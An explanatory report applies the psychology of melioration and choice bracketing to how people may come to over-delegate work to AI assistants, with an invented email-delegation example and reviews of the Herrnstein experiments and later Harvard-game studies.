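# Melioration and narrow choice bracketing as a model of gradual overreliance on AI

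## How can taking the better option each time leave a person worse off?

Melioration is the tendency to choose whichever option is more rewarding now while ignoring how that choice changes later rewards. Narrow choice bracketing is the related habit of judging each choice separately from the others it combines with. Psychologists and economists developed these ideas to explain why people settle into patterns, such as overwork or too little exercise, that they would not have chosen as a whole. Together, the ideas suggest how someone might come to rely too much on an AI assistant without ever making a decision that looks wrong at the time.

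An office worker might ask an AI assistant to draft a reply to an angry client. The draft is good and saves her fifteen minutes. Over the next few months she hands over her other difficult emails, then most of the long ones, and finally all of them, even two-line replies. Each request saves time when she makes it. But if she meanwhile becomes slow at writing on her own, no longer remembers her clients' affairs, and catches fewer mistakes in the drafts, her correspondence as a whole may go worse than it did before she had the assistant, even though she couldn't identify any one request as the mistake.

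Whether this happens to real users is an empirical question. Applying melioration to AI is a hypothesis that combines older research on repeated choice with recent research on how people rely on AI systems.

### What counts as overreliance

Delegation here means having an AI assistant do all or the main part of a task that the person could have attempted. Unaided performance is how well the person does a task when the AI is unavailable. Overreliance is delegating more than serves the person's own long-run aims, regardless of what an employer or teacher might prefer.

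AI researchers often use "overreliance" differently. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the common definition, which is adopting a system's output when it is wrong or delegating to the system when delegation is undesirable. Its example is a programmer who accepts suggested code with security holes in it, despite having the expertise to act differently. This report uses "uncritical acceptance" for adopting an AI answer without enough checking. Uncritical acceptance involves a single decision, so it can happen even to someone who uses an assistant once a year. Ibrahim and colleagues use a separate term, "overdependence", for the long-run pattern in which people use AI more often than necessary and let it replace their own judgment and learning. The email writer's problem is mostly overdependence.

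A person can delegate too much to AI over time without ever accepting its output uncritically, and the reverse is also possible. A worker might check every AI draft line by line and still delegate too much, if checking does not maintain her own writing skills. Another might delegate rarely but send the one bad draft unread. In much of the measurement work that Ibrahim and colleagues review, a person judges a case, receives advice from an AI and then accepts or rejects it. Such studies can detect uncritical acceptance, but they cannot show that someone delegates too much over a year, because that requires knowing what the person wants and what a different pattern of use would have brought her.

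Heavy reliance is also often worthwhile. If the worker has no wish to write well, never has to write without the assistant, and gets equally good drafts however many she requests, then handing over every email does her no harm later. An observer therefore can't learn much from the number of requests alone about whether she relies too much. Someone who refuses a useful assistant out of distrust, or because they overrate their own drafts, makes the opposite error and misses a benefit. Ibrahim and colleagues call this underreliance.

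### From the matching law to internalities

The theory started with pigeons. In 1961 Richard Herrnstein, a psychologist, reported an experiment in which the birds could peck at either of two buttons, each of which delivered food at its own rate. The share of pecks that a bird gave to a button tended to equal the share of its food that came from that button. This is the matching law. With B₁ and B₂ for the amounts of behavior that go to the two options, and R₁ and R₂ for the rewards obtained from them, it reads

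B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

which is the same as R₁/B₁ = R₂/B₂. Each option ends up earning the same reward per unit of behavior. Later researchers found the pattern in mice, rats, monkeys and humans, according to *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward*, though the fit is loose: in most studies animals choose the better option somewhat less than the law prescribes.

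The matching law describes where behavior settles. Herrnstein and his collaborator William Vaughan proposed melioration in 1980 as the process that takes it there. Zschache (2016), in *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games*, quotes their rule, that behavior shifts toward "higher local rates of reinforcement", and gives the formal version they later published:

dp₁/dt = f(v₁ − v₂)

Here p₁ is the relative frequency with which the person has chosen option 1, v₁ and v₂ are the local rates, meaning the reward obtained from each option divided by the time spent on it, and f is an increasing function that equals zero when the two rates are equal. The person therefore chooses the option with the higher local rate more often, until the rates are equal or one option has completely replaced the other. The equation specifies the direction of change but not its speed. It also has no term for how today's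 choice will change v₁ and v₂ tomorrow, and the rest of the argument depends on this omission.

The contrasting rule, maximization, is to choose the mix of options that gives the highest total payoff over the whole series, including later effects. The two rules very often lead to the same choice. Anyone offered $5 or $10 takes the $10, and Herrnstein (1990), in *Rational Choice Theory*, points out that such cases don't show whether a person is meliorating or maximizing. The rules lead to different choices only when choosing an option changes the options' later payoffs.

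In *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) introduced the term "internality" for this situation, by analogy with an externality in economics. A factory creates an externality when it ignores the smoke it blows over its neighbors. An internality is an effect of a person's choice on their own later payoffs that they ignore or underweigh when choosing.

Internalities cause most of their harm when a pattern of behavior builds up from many small decisions. Herrnstein and Prelec (1991), in *Melioration*, call these distributed choices, such as how often to exercise, how much to save, how to divide one's leisure, and how much freelance work to take on. They observe that people's complaints about their own conduct are concentrated among these choices, and they hold that the resulting patterns are predictably worse than they could be by the person's own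 preferences. Herrnstein applies this to character: nobody decides to become a glutton, but the habit develops through many small choices, most of them barely blameworthy. Delegating email looks like a distributed choice. The worker chose a draft on Tuesday and another on Wednesday, without ever considering whether to delegate all of them.

### Caviar, tennis and the weight μ

Herrnstein and colleagues' standard illustration is a person who eats only hamburger and caviar, both free. Hamburger tastes the same however much of it the person has had lately. Caviar tastes much better at first but quickly loses its appeal if eaten often. A maximizer sometimes eats hamburger even when caviar would taste better, so that caviar remains a treat. A meliorator eats caviar whenever it tastes even slightly better, until it tastes no better than hamburger.

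An unlimited free supply of caviar brings the meliorator no benefit in the long run. Hamburger has kept its value throughout, but the value of caviar has fallen to the same level, so the average meal is now worth exactly as much as a hamburger.

Herrnstein's tennis riddle shows how natural the rule feels. A player whose opponent has come to the net can lob or hit a passing shot, and each works better when the opponent doesn't expect it. In the riddle, a lob wins the point 90% of the time when unexpected and 10% when fully expected, while a passing shot wins 40% when unexpected and 30% when fully expected. In informal questioning rather than an experiment, Herrnstein asked many people, some of them devotees of rational choice theory, how they would decide. Almost everyone who played along confidently gave the same sensible-sounding answer: use the more effective shot until the surprise wears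 off, then switch, and repeat. That policy settles at about two-thirds lobs, where either shot wins roughly 37% of the time. The best mix is close to 40% lobs and wins about 44%. To keep to it, the player must often hit a passing shot even though a lob is more likely to win, since at that mix a lob wins well over half the time and a passing shot about a third.

Real people need not sit at either extreme, so Herrnstein and colleagues attach a weight, μ, to the later effect. In words, the person values one more helping of caviar at

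its effect on utility now + μ × its effect on utility later

When μ = 0, the second term vanishes and the person meliorates, whereas when μ = 1, the term counts in full and the person maximizes. Values in between describe someone who is partly aware of the later effect but gives it too little weight. If there is no internality, the second term is zero and μ makes no difference.

### A worked example with an assistant

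The same arithmetic applies to delegating tasks to an AI. Every number in this example is invented to show the mechanism, and none is an estimate of the effect of any real assistant.

Let x be the share of the worker's last 20 emails that she delegated. The number of recent choices that determine the current payoffs is the averaging window, here 20. Score each email by its worth to her after subtracting the effort. A delegated email yields 12 − 6x points and one that she writes herself yields 8 − 2x. For somebody new to the assistant, then, it is clearly better, 12 against 8. The negative terms are the internality. The more she has delegated lately, the worse she briefs the assistant and catches its slips, and the rustier she is on her own. Her average per email is

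x(12 − 6x) + (1 − x)(8 − 2x) = 8 + 2x − 4x²

| Share delegated (x) | Delegated email | Unaided email | Average per email | Gain now from delegating one more | Total cost over the next 20 emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 8.25 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.25 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The average peaks at x = 0.25, where she delegates one email in four and gets 8.25 per email, slightly more than the 8 she would get with no assistant. At that point a delegated email is worth 10.5 and an unaided one 7.5, so delegating the next email appears to gain her 3 points. But it also raises x by 0.05 for the next 20 emails, which lowers the value of each delegated email by 0.3 and each unaided one by 0.1. At her current mix, she loses an average of 0.15 per email, or 3 points over the 20 emails, which cancels the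 gain.

The gain and the loss both total 3 points, but the gain comes all at once, while the loss is spread over twenty emails at 0.15 points each. Each email is worth about 8 points, so the normal variation between easy and hard emails would easily hide a loss that small.

Beyond x = 0.25, each further delegation lowers the worker's overall yield, but the assistant's lead on the current email is 4 − 4x, which stays positive until x = 1. Melioration therefore leads her to delegate every email. At that point both kinds of email yield 6, a quarter less than she got before she had the assistant. A quick test won't reveal the problem, because one email written by hand also yields 6, and its benefit is spread over the next 20 emails, raising each by 0.3.

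A person with partial foresight, who gives the later cost a weight μ below 1, stops delegating more emails when the gain now equals μ times the later cost. That happens when 4 − 4x = μ(2 + 4x), so she delegates a share x = (2 − μ)/(2 + 2μ). At μ = 0.8 she delegates a third of her emails and averages 8.22, very near the best. At μ = 0.5 she delegates half of them and averages 8, the same as without the assistant, and at any lower weight she is worse off than without it. The cutoff of 0.5 depends on the invented payoffs.

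A longer averaging window doesn't change these totals, but it makes the loss harder to see. With a window of 200 emails, one more delegation at x = 0.25 takes 0.015 off each of the next 200, and the sum is still 3. Herrnstein and colleagues make the general point that a long window makes the internality slower to show but no milder. Their example is an evening at the office. One evening does little to family life, but many evenings may do a great deal of damage, which a few evenings at home will not quickly repair. If writing skill fades over months, the relevant window for email is long.

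### What has to be true for the person to end up worse off

The worker ends up below her starting point only because delegation makes her own writing worse. Suppose it had no such effect, so that an unaided email always yielded 8. The assistant's drafts still get worse with use, at 12 − 6x, and she still meliorates. She now stops at x = 2/3, where a delegated email also yields 8, so her average is 8. As in the caviar case, she wastes the benefit of the assistant but is no worse off than when she started.

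The result does not depend on the numbers. If the unaided payoff stays the same, a meliorator cannot settle below it, because she goes back to doing the work herself as soon as using the assistant becomes the worse option. She can end up worse off than with no assistant only if her unaided payoff also falls. Much of the case for applying melioration to AI therefore depends on whether using the assistant lowers later unaided performance. If it does not, the theory still allows for wasteful overuse, but not for overuse that leaves her worse off than if she had never had the assistant.

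The case where both options lose value matches a model of addiction that Herrnstein describes from his work with Drazen Prelec. In that model, the addictive option loses value steeply as the person takes more of it, and heavy use also lowers the value of the alternatives. The defining feature is that total abstinence leaves the person better off than the point to which melioration leads, even though moderate use would be better than either. The email example fits this pattern, with a value of 8 for no use, 6 for full delegation and 8.25 for the right amount. "Addiction" here means only this pattern. The model requires neither a chemical nor a craving, and Herrnstein applies it equally to overwork and to stale romances.

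A person can therefore be better off with fewer options. Precommitment means restricting one's own later options in advance, or making them harder to take. In the example, a worker who would otherwise delegate every email gains 2 points per email from a flat ban on the assistant, and slightly more from a cap of one delegated email in four. Herrnstein and colleagues presume that many customs exist at least partly to restrict choices in this way, because people left to themselves tend to choose badly. They mention the nine-to-five working day, three meals a day and the daily cocktail before supper. This is speculation, but if they are right, a new technology poses a particular difficulty because people start using it before such customs have had time to form.

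### When the assistant's lead grows

In the example so far, the assistant loses value faster than the worker does, so its lead shrinks as she delegates more. Suppose instead that her own skill suffers more, so that a delegated email yields 10 − 4x and an unaided one 8 − 6x, again with invented numbers. The average is then 8 − 4x + 2x², which falls from 8 at x = 0 to 6 at x = 1, so she would do best never to delegate. Yet the assistant's lead, 2 + 2x, grows from 2 points to 4 as she delegates more.

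By the end, the assistant seems twice as useful to the worker as it did at the beginning. Her comparison is accurate, since a delegated email is worth 6 to her and an unaided one only 2, but it doesn't show her that the gap widened because she got worse at writing emails herself. User surveys have the same limitation. A user might say "I could not do without it now" because the assistant has improved, because they have learned to use it well, or because their own ability has dropped.

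Herrnstein and colleagues use the workaholic to illustrate this trap. Long hours damage relations with family and friends. As time at home becomes less rewarding, work becomes relatively more attractive, so "the more harm the bad habit has wrought", the more time the person shifts to it, until melioration reaches its equilibrium. The payoffs they built to mimic the workaholic in the laboratory only partly match this account. Both activities become less rewarding with overwork, but work declines faster, as in the shrinking-lead example above. The growing-lead numbers are closer to their verbal account.

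The difference matters most to someone who wants to stop delegating. With a shrinking lead, the fully reliant worker can go back to writing by hand without losing anything, since her first unaided email is worth 6, the same as a delegated one, and later ones are worth more. With a growing lead, her first unaided email is worth 2, when a delegated one would have been worth 6. Her fifteenth is the first worth more than the 6 she gave up, and her running total does not overtake what full delegation would have earned until the thirty-second. Cutting down slightly also makes little difference, since going from delegating all her emails to nine in ten raises the average from 6 to 6.02. A sensible person who tried either approach for an afternoon would conclude that it does not work.

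### Where bracketing comes in

Melioration is about which payoffs a person compares, while bracketing is about how many choices she considers together. In *Choice Bracketing*, Read, Loewenstein and Rabin (1999) distinguished narrow bracketing, which means judging each choice on its own, from broad bracketing, which means judging a set of choices by their combined result. They reviewed research on many kinds of decisions and concluded that people often fail to bracket broadly when they could. Broad bracketing generally gives better results because it lets people take all the consequences of their actions into account.

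Under narrow bracketing, the email writer asks only whether to delegate the current email. In the shrinking-lead example, at x = 0.25, delegating it scores 10.5 points and writing it herself scores 7.5, so she delegates. Under broad bracketing, she asks what share of her next 200 emails to delegate. Once each pattern has settled, delegating one in four totals 1,650 points and delegating all of them totals 1,200, so she can easily see that delegating one in four is better.

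Broad bracketing helps only if a person knows that delegation affects later payoffs. Suppose someone considers all 200 emails together but doesn't know this. She multiplies 12 points per delegated email by 200, gets 2,400, and delegates everything. She ends up making the same choice as she would through melioration, but sooner. Conversely, she may know that she is losing her skill and still consider each email by itself because it is due in ten minutes. Narrow bracketing can therefore produce melioration, but so can ignorance of the internality, the effect of her choices on her own later payoffs. Broader bracketing helps only with the first problem.

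Read and colleagues also say that narrower bracketing is sometimes the better way to decide. This could be true in the example, where the ideal amount of delegation beats none by only a quarter of a point per email. If the worker spent much effort working out her ideal share, that effort could easily outweigh the gain. Avoiding full delegation would justify far more thought, because full delegation loses her 2.25 points per email.

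### Why people might ignore the later effect

Maximizing requires more knowledge and calculation than meliorating. According to Herrnstein and colleagues, a maximizer must know the current payoff of each option, know that the internality exists and how large it is, and be able to work out the best mix of options from these facts. A meliorator needs to know only the current payoffs. Zschache's computer version of melioration only has to keep a running average of past rewards for each option, pick the option with the higher average, and occasionally try one at random.

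Herrnstein and colleagues tentatively distinguish cognitive from motivational reasons why a person may fall short of the maximizer's requirements, though they do not claim that a full theory of μ would need the distinction. In the cognitive case, the worker may not notice that her writing is getting worse, or may notice but fail to see what it implies for the next email. In the motivational case, she may understand the whole situation and delegate anyway because the relief is immediate and the harm comes later, much as a workaholic may know about the overwork and find it irresistible. The distinction matters in practice because information might help a worker who has not noticed the decline but would do little for one who already understands the situation.

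Some habits are easier to keep track of than others. Herrnstein and colleagues remark that coworkers and family will tell a person how many evenings they spend at the office, that people know less about how much they have eaten recently, and that they know least about how close they are to a serious drinking problem. The share of emails a person delegates probably falls somewhere in the middle, since she could count them if she thought to. The fall in her unaided performance is harder to see, because if she delegates every email, she no longer produces any unaided work to judge it by.

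Melioration does not explain all human choice, and its proponents Herrnstein and colleagues call it "clearly inadequate" as a general theory. Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013), in *Melioration as rational choice*, summarize the theory as the claim that a "myopic tendency" toward higher local rewards governs choice. Without qualification, that claim is plainly too strong. People avoid drugs because they fear addiction, go hungry in the afternoon to enjoy dinner, and put up with boring exercise. Some people presumably write their own emails instead of using AI for similar reasons. The 1993 experiments were designed to find out which conditions push people toward one rule or the other.

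## When do people follow the immediate payoff in experiments?

Before 1993, most of the evidence for melioration came from animals. Herrnstein and colleagues report that in a typical study, rats or pigeons chose between two feeding schedules and lost between a quarter and a third of the rewards they could have had. In 1986, Herrnstein, Drazen Prelec and William Vaughan ran the earliest test on human volunteers. They found little sign that people did much better than animals, even though people can count, plan and talk a problem through.

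### Two seconds now, four seconds later

Each volunteer sat in a booth with two keys and a light. Whenever the light was on, pressing either key earned two cents. The light then went off for a few seconds, and the choice of key affected only the length of this wait. At any given moment, key 1 brought a wait two seconds shorter than key 2, but both waits grew longer as more of the last ten presses were on key 1. After 100 practice choices, the volunteers had ten minutes to earn as much as they could. They knew that making more choices would earn them more money, but the experimenters did not explain what controlled the waits.

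Someone who always pressed key 1 waited six seconds each time and earned 67% as much as someone who always pressed key 2, who waited four. Each press of key 1 saved two seconds immediately but added 0.4 seconds to each of ten waits, or four seconds in all. None of the 17 people maximized their earnings. All but one pressed key 1 more often than key 2, and more than 40% of them pressed it at least nine times in ten, which is close to the worst possible policy.

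Practice didn't obviously help. Herrnstein reports that some people worked through several sessions without any systematic change in their choices. He and his co-authors had tried the task themselves, and he describes a two-second difference as "hard to disregard". He adds that people sometimes sensed that their choices affected the waits but didn't know what to do with that information.

A single experiment with one set of payoffs can't show which feature of the task led people to follow the immediate payoff. It could have been the delayed side effect, the use of waiting time as the payoff, or the lack of any explanation. The 1993 experiments varied these features.

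### The money machine

Volunteers at Harvard and the University of Chicago operated a "money machine" on a computer screen. Pressing the left or right arrow key made a coin drop from the hopper on that side. In some versions the coins differed in value, and in others every coin was worth a cent but some took longer to fall. Sessions lasted about an hour or less and paid roughly $10. A consistent maximizer typically earned about 50% more than a consistent meliorator.

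To compare people across different payoffs, Herrnstein and colleagues scored each person's choices on two indexes. The first is

melioration index = 1 − |MEL − CHOICE| / |MAX − MEL|

where CHOICE is the share of right-hand choices the person made, and MEL and MAX are the shares that melioration and maximization predict. A score of 1 means that the person chose exactly as a meliorator would. The maximization index swaps the roles of MEL and MAX. The two scores usually add up to about 1, although they need not, since a person can overshoot either target.

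| Experiment | Payoff | Condition | Melioration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (64 people) | Coin value, "workaholic" payoffs | Window of 6 | 0.17 |
| | | Window of 20 | 0.31 |
| 2 (16 people) | Coin value, "caviar" payoffs | Window of 6, first session | 0.47 |
| | | Window of 20, first session | 0.73 |
| | | Window of 6, second session | 0.50 |
| | | Window of 20, second session | 0.49 |
| 3 (44 people) | Coin value, constant gap | Window of 10 | 0.31 |
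| | Delay, constant gap | Window of 10 | 0.78 |
| 4 (64 people) | Delay, constant gap | Gaining coins, window of 3 | 0.46 |
| | | Gaining coins, window of 10 | 0.85 |
| | | Losing coins, window of 3 | 0.39 |
| | | Losing coins, window of 10 | 0.74 |
| 5 (36 people) | Delay, constant gap | No hint | 0.86 |
| | | Medium hint | 0.73 |
| | | Strong hint | 0.40 |

People came close to pure melioration under some conditions and fairly close to maximization under others.

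### How quickly the side effect appears

One of the most consistent findings is that people maximize less when the averaging window is longer. In the first experiment, which used the workaholic payoffs, the left hopper stood for work and the right one for time at home. Maximizing meant choosing right about 86% of the time, and meliorating meant choosing it about 20% of the time. The average maximization index was 0.81 with a window of 6 and 0.67 with a window of 20. Participants mostly did well, and they improved during the session. Half of them also saw an arrow whose position showed their recent share of right-hand choices, but they weren't told what it meant, and it made no significant difference.

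In the second experiment, each of 16 people tried both windows, one after the other, with payoffs modeled on the caviar example. With the window of 20, the melioration index was 0.73 for those who started with it and 0.49 for those who had first had a session with the window of 6. Perhaps people who had seen a side effect appear quickly were more likely to look for one that appeared slowly, but each figure comes from only eight people.

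In the fourth experiment, lengthening the window from 3 to 10 choices raised the melioration index from 0.46 to 0.85 when people were gaining coins. At about five seconds per choice, the two windows covered roughly 15 and 50 seconds of the person's past. Even people with the short window were far from maximizing.

Longer windows also made people differ more from one another, and a fair number split their choices about evenly. Herrnstein and colleagues point out that an even split could result from guessing, so some people who failed to maximize were probably following no rule at all rather than meliorating.

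### Saving time and earning money

The third experiment directly compared payoffs in time and money. For 24 people, the right-hand coin always fell two seconds faster than the left-hand one, but choosing it slowed both, as in the 1986 task. For the other 20, the right-hand coin was always worth 0.3 cents more, but choosing it lowered the value of both. In both versions, a person who always chose the currently better side earned two-thirds of the maximum, but the melioration index was 0.78 when the payoff was time and 0.31 when it was money.

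Both groups also worked with payoffs whose gap shrank and then reversed as the mix of choices changed. With these payoffs, the index was close to 0.5 for both time and money. Herrnstein and colleagues think such payoffs make a poor test because the two options become hard to tell apart near the melioration point.

They offer two explanations for the difference between time and money. The cognitive explanation is that a coin's value appears on the screen as a number, while people have to estimate a delay, so a gradual change in delays is harder to notice. The motivational explanation is that people experience a saved second immediately but can't spend the money until after the session, so impatience has a stronger effect when the payoff is time.

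The fourth experiment was an attempt to isolate impatience. In one session each falling coin added a cent to the person's earnings, and in the other it took a cent away. When coins are losses, the person wants them to fall as slowly as possible. The right choice is then the side with the quicker coin, because choosing it slows down later coins. An impatient person who wants each coin to drop soon will do badly in the first session and well in the second. Keeping track of losses is, if anything, harder than keeping track of gains, so better performance with losses would suggest impatience rather than confusion. People did slightly better with losses, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), so this is weak evidence for a small effect.

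### Telling people about the internality

If people meliorate because they don't know about the later effect, then telling them about it should make them stop. In the fifth experiment, 36 people did the delay task, split into three groups of 12. One group got the ordinary instructions. The second also read that choosing one side repeatedly "may increase or decrease the speed of payoff" from both sides, or affect the two differently. The third read which side sped up both payoffs and which slowed both down.

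During the last third of the session, the melioration index was 0.86 with no hint, 0.73 with the medium hint and 0.40 with the strong one. The hints helped, but even though the strong hint nearly told people which button to press, only three of the 12 who got it came close to maximizing. Two still meliorated, and the rest fell in between.

In interviews afterwards, people who had meliorated often explained clearly that they had picked the shorter delay each time, but they hadn't realized that no policy was less efficient. In the group without a hint, those who explained their choices best had tended to do worst. Several people who had received a hint could state a reasonable rule for maximizing but had still chosen wrongly on more than a quarter of the late trials. When the experimenters asked people why they had gone against the instructions, some had no clear answer. Others said that they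 hadn't fully believed the hint, or that the results of their own choices had made them doubt it.

That last answer makes sense given the payoffs. Each time a person tried the recommended side, the wait was two seconds longer than on the other side, while the benefit was spread in small amounts over the following choices. A person who judged the hint by the immediate wait would conclude that it was wrong.

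### When experience makes things worse

Experience in these tasks did not reliably lead people to maximize. People improved during the first experiment, where the payoffs were coin values. In the third, those working for coin value moved toward maximization during their first session, while those working for shorter delays moved toward melioration. In the fifth, the medium hint influenced people less as they gathered their own evidence. They chose the quicker side 58% of the time during the first two-thirds of the session and 73% in the last third.

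Pigeons show the same drift over a longer period. Herrnstein describes two birds that happened to start a new pair of feeding schedules with close to the mix of choices that would earn the most food. Over several weeks of daily sessions, they moved steadily toward the matching point, where both options yield food at the same rate, and this shift lost them more than a third of their food.

People and pigeons do learn from experience, but they often learn only which option is better right now. Most of the 1993 results fit the cognitive account, since people did better whenever the internality was easier to detect. The hint experiment fits either the cognitive or the motivational account. Someone who knows the rule and breaks it may not have really understood it, or may have found the shorter wait too tempting. Herrnstein and colleagues say they disagreed among themselves about which account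 the experiment supports, mainly because they each drew the line between cognitive and motivational causes differently.

### Adding feedback and cues

Later researchers mostly used a version of the task called the Harvard game. One option is always better at the moment, but choosing it lowers the payoff of both options for the next several choices. In Tunney and Shanks's *A Re-examination of Melioration and Rational Choice* (2002), people maximized when the size of the payoff varied, but tended to meliorate when each choice paid a fixed amount with a varying probability. Melioration was weaker when the payoffs were losses or when people could explore the task before the test began.

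Neth, Sims and Gray (2006), in *Melioration Dominates Maximization*, used feedback to try to get people to maximize in the harder, probabilistic version of the task. Thirty students each made 800 choices, and each choice paid either two cents or nothing. Consistent maximization would earn an expected $10.67, and consistent melioration $5.33. Every ten choices, two of the three groups read a message comparing their expected earnings if they continued as they were with those from the best strategy. The forecast covered the next 20 choices for one group and the rest of the session for the other.

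| Feedback | Average earnings | Choices of the better long-run option | People who favored it overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7.27 | 37.8% | 1 of 10 |
| Forecast for the next 20 choices | $7.81 | 46.3% | 2 of 10 |
| Forecast to the end of the session | $8.18 | 55.2% | 3 of 10 |

The averages rose in the expected direction, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and 20 of the 30 people significantly favored the meliorating option. The few who discovered steady maximization rarely went back to meliorating. Students learned from the messages how much more they could earn with the best strategy, but not what that strategy was.

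Neth and colleagues explain why their earlier attempt, which used a shorter horizon, could not have worked. Over just ten choices, melioration can still be the better policy. Suppose someone has chosen only the meliorating option for a while. She can expect 3.3 rewards from the next ten choices if she carries on, but only 3.0 if she switches completely, because her old choices still depress the payoffs. Over 20 choices, she can expect 9.7 rewards if she switches and 6.7 if she doesn't. Switching therefore looks worse in a trial about as long as the averaging window, and she would have to persist for roughly twice as long to see the benefit.

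Neth and colleagues also built a simple simulated learner that credits each reward to a set number of recent choices. When it credited only the latest choice, it meliorated. It reliably maximized only when it also credited at least the four choices before that. Even when it credited eight choices, it took more than 200 trials for 80% of the simulated runs to find the best strategy. The students' decisions to stay with an option or switch were related mainly to the last one or two outcomes. They suggest that human working memory may be too small to link rewards to enough past choices.

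If memory is the obstacle, showing people where they stand should help. Gureckis and Love (2009), in *Short-term gains, long-term pains*, tested this with a game in which people choose between two robots that produce oxygen on Mars. One robot always produces more right now, but using it reduces the later output of both. Some players also saw a row of indicator lights that tracked the game's hidden state, which was how often they had recently picked the robot that was better in the long run. Players whose lights matched the state were better at resisting the short-term option. Otto, Gureckis and colleagues (2009), in *Navigating through abstract decision spaces*, used the same kind of task and describe several studies in which similar simple cues helped. The same year, Stillwell and Tunney reduced melioration in the Harvard game by simplifying the decision outcomes. Sims and colleagues group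 this result with the work on cues.

The benefit is less certain than these reports suggest. *The Impact of Perceptual Aliasing on Exploration and Learning* (Zaval and Gureckis, 2010), a larger follow-up with 180 players, compared displays with no lights, two, five and ten. Players with ten lights, one for each state, did better than those with two or five, but their advantage over players with no lights fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Players with five lights did worst. Each of their lights stood for two quite different states, so the same light could mean poor payoffs at one time and good ones at another. A cue that is only loosely tied to the hidden state may be no better than no cue.

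In *You don't want to know what you're missing*, Otto and Love (2010) showed people what they would have gained at each point by choosing the other option. Although this information was accurate, it severely impaired people's ability to choose for the long run. Otto and Love attribute this to the information drawing attention to the short-term option's immediate advantage. The hints and indicator lights gave information about the later effect, whereas this display made the current gap between the options more vivid.

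### Could melioration be the rational choice?

Sims and colleagues object to the usual reading of all these experiments. They argue that experimenters can see melioration is a mistake because they already know how the payoffs work. Participants have to find this out, which may be so difficult that melioration is a sensible response to the evidence they have.

Sims and colleagues had 12 students play the probabilistic game for 800 choices. Seven significantly favored melioration and three favored maximization. The researchers then asked what an ideal learner, with no limits on memory or attention, would have believed after seeing exactly what each student had seen. This learner had to work out how many past choices matter, which sequences of past choices are equivalent, and how likely a reward is in each case. It began with no preference for the true answer.

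For about half of the students, the ideal learner would have estimated halfway through the game that steady maximization had the lowest long-run payoff and steady melioration the highest. Twenty-four simulated copies of the learner also settled on a mix that favored melioration when they played the game, although they were designed to maximize their total reward.

The game is extremely hard to learn. A learner that picked between the options at random would need more than 20,000 choices, which Sims and colleagues put at close to 24 hours in the laboratory, before it could tell that maximization was better. Choosing the long-run option three times out of four doesn't solve the problem, because the occasional lapse then pays off almost every time and makes melioration look excellent. Making long runs of the same choice does work. A learner that repeated its last choice three-quarters of the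 time would discover the true payoffs within about as many choices as the students had, but players get no hint to do this.

The same analysis accounts for several of the earlier findings. Cutting the averaging window from ten choices to five makes learning about a hundred times faster. Cues to the hidden state also speed up learning, as does being told that payoffs depend on the number of recent choices of each kind. Even with that information, accurate learning takes several thousand trials.

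The evidence for a motivational cause is also hard to interpret. Sims and colleagues cite studies in which impulsive people, and people recovering from drug addiction, were more likely to meliorate, and one in which an extra memory task had a similar effect. The first two findings could reflect short-sightedness, but if impulsive people choose more erratically, they will also make fewer long runs of the same choice and so see less of the evidence that could correct them.

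This is a good argument against calling the participants irrational, but a weaker one against melioration as a description of what people do, since most of these participants still favored the option with the higher immediate payoff. The ideal learner was also designed without prior knowledge of how choices affect payoffs. People tend to expect simple, steadily rising relationships, and Sims and colleagues acknowledge that this could let people outperform the ideal learner. Uncertainty also doesn't fully explain why some people in the 1993 experiment stated the right rule but didn't follow it. Similarly, Sims and colleagues note that many smokers know what smoking does to them, and say their analysis is not evidence for or against the rationality of smoking.

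### How local is a "local rate"?

Staddon (1992), in *Rationality, melioration and law-of-effect models for choice*, objected to the theory itself. Replying to Herrnstein's 1990 article, he argued that economic models were better, and melioration worse, than Herrnstein claimed. He thought rational choice theory was too flexible rather than wrong, and that melioration was poorly defined.

Melioration depends on local rates of reward, but the principle doesn't specify how long a stretch of behavior counts as local. In the two-key task, that length determines which key looks better. Key 1 is two seconds faster on a single press, but over a run of 50 presses on each key, key 1 averages about 5.6 seconds and key 2 about 4.4. Someone who compared runs of that length would still be choosing whichever option had recently done better, yet she would end up maximizing. Unless the theory fixes the length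 in advance, it can fit either result.

Staddon and Herrnstein held similar views on flexibility. Herrnstein had himself complained that rational choice theorists can explain any behavior by inferring whatever preferences would make it rational. Sims and colleagues make much the same complaint about defending maximization by supposing that people maximize something other than their total reward. If that something gives little weight to the future, they say, the difference between maximization and melioration becomes blurred.

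A simulated learner built by Neth and colleagues offers a more constructive answer to the charge of vagueness, though nobody seems to have written it up as a reply. The learner has a single setting for how many choices share the credit for a reward. At the low end it meliorates, and toward the high end it maximizes. This makes "local" a quantity to estimate instead of a matter of definition. The experiments suggest that for most people in these tasks it is small, perhaps one or two choices. It is still unclear what counts as an option. Herrnstein and colleagues took the two options as given and noted that a fuller theory would explain how people divide up their choices. For an office worker, "delegate this email" and "delegate anything to do with this client" are different options with different track records.

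### From coins to assistants

None of these experiments involved an AI assistant or a skill that a person could lose. A computer program changed the payoffs. Applying the results to AI is therefore an inference, but several of the conditions that favored melioration seem to be present when people delegate to an assistant.

The reward for using AI is often time saved. In experiments with equal stakes, people mostly maximized when working for larger coins and mostly meliorated when working for shorter waits. A worker who delegates an email to AI gets a draft in seconds and feels the relief immediately. Some of the reward is better writing, which may be closer to the coin case, although a draft has no stated value.

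If writing skill fades at all with disuse, the averaging window is also likely to be far longer than in the 1993 experiments. The longest window there was 20 choices, which took a few minutes at most, and that was enough to weaken people's performance. An afternoon without the assistant would be too short a test, for the same reason that ten choices were too short in the Harvard game. The worker would learn little from continuous use or occasional breaks, but she might learn a good deal from a long run of unaided work.

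The assistant's immediate advantage is also always visible. A button beside every reply box that offers a draft constantly reminds her what she gives up by writing the reply herself. This closely resembles the display that hurt participants' performance in Otto and Love's experiment.

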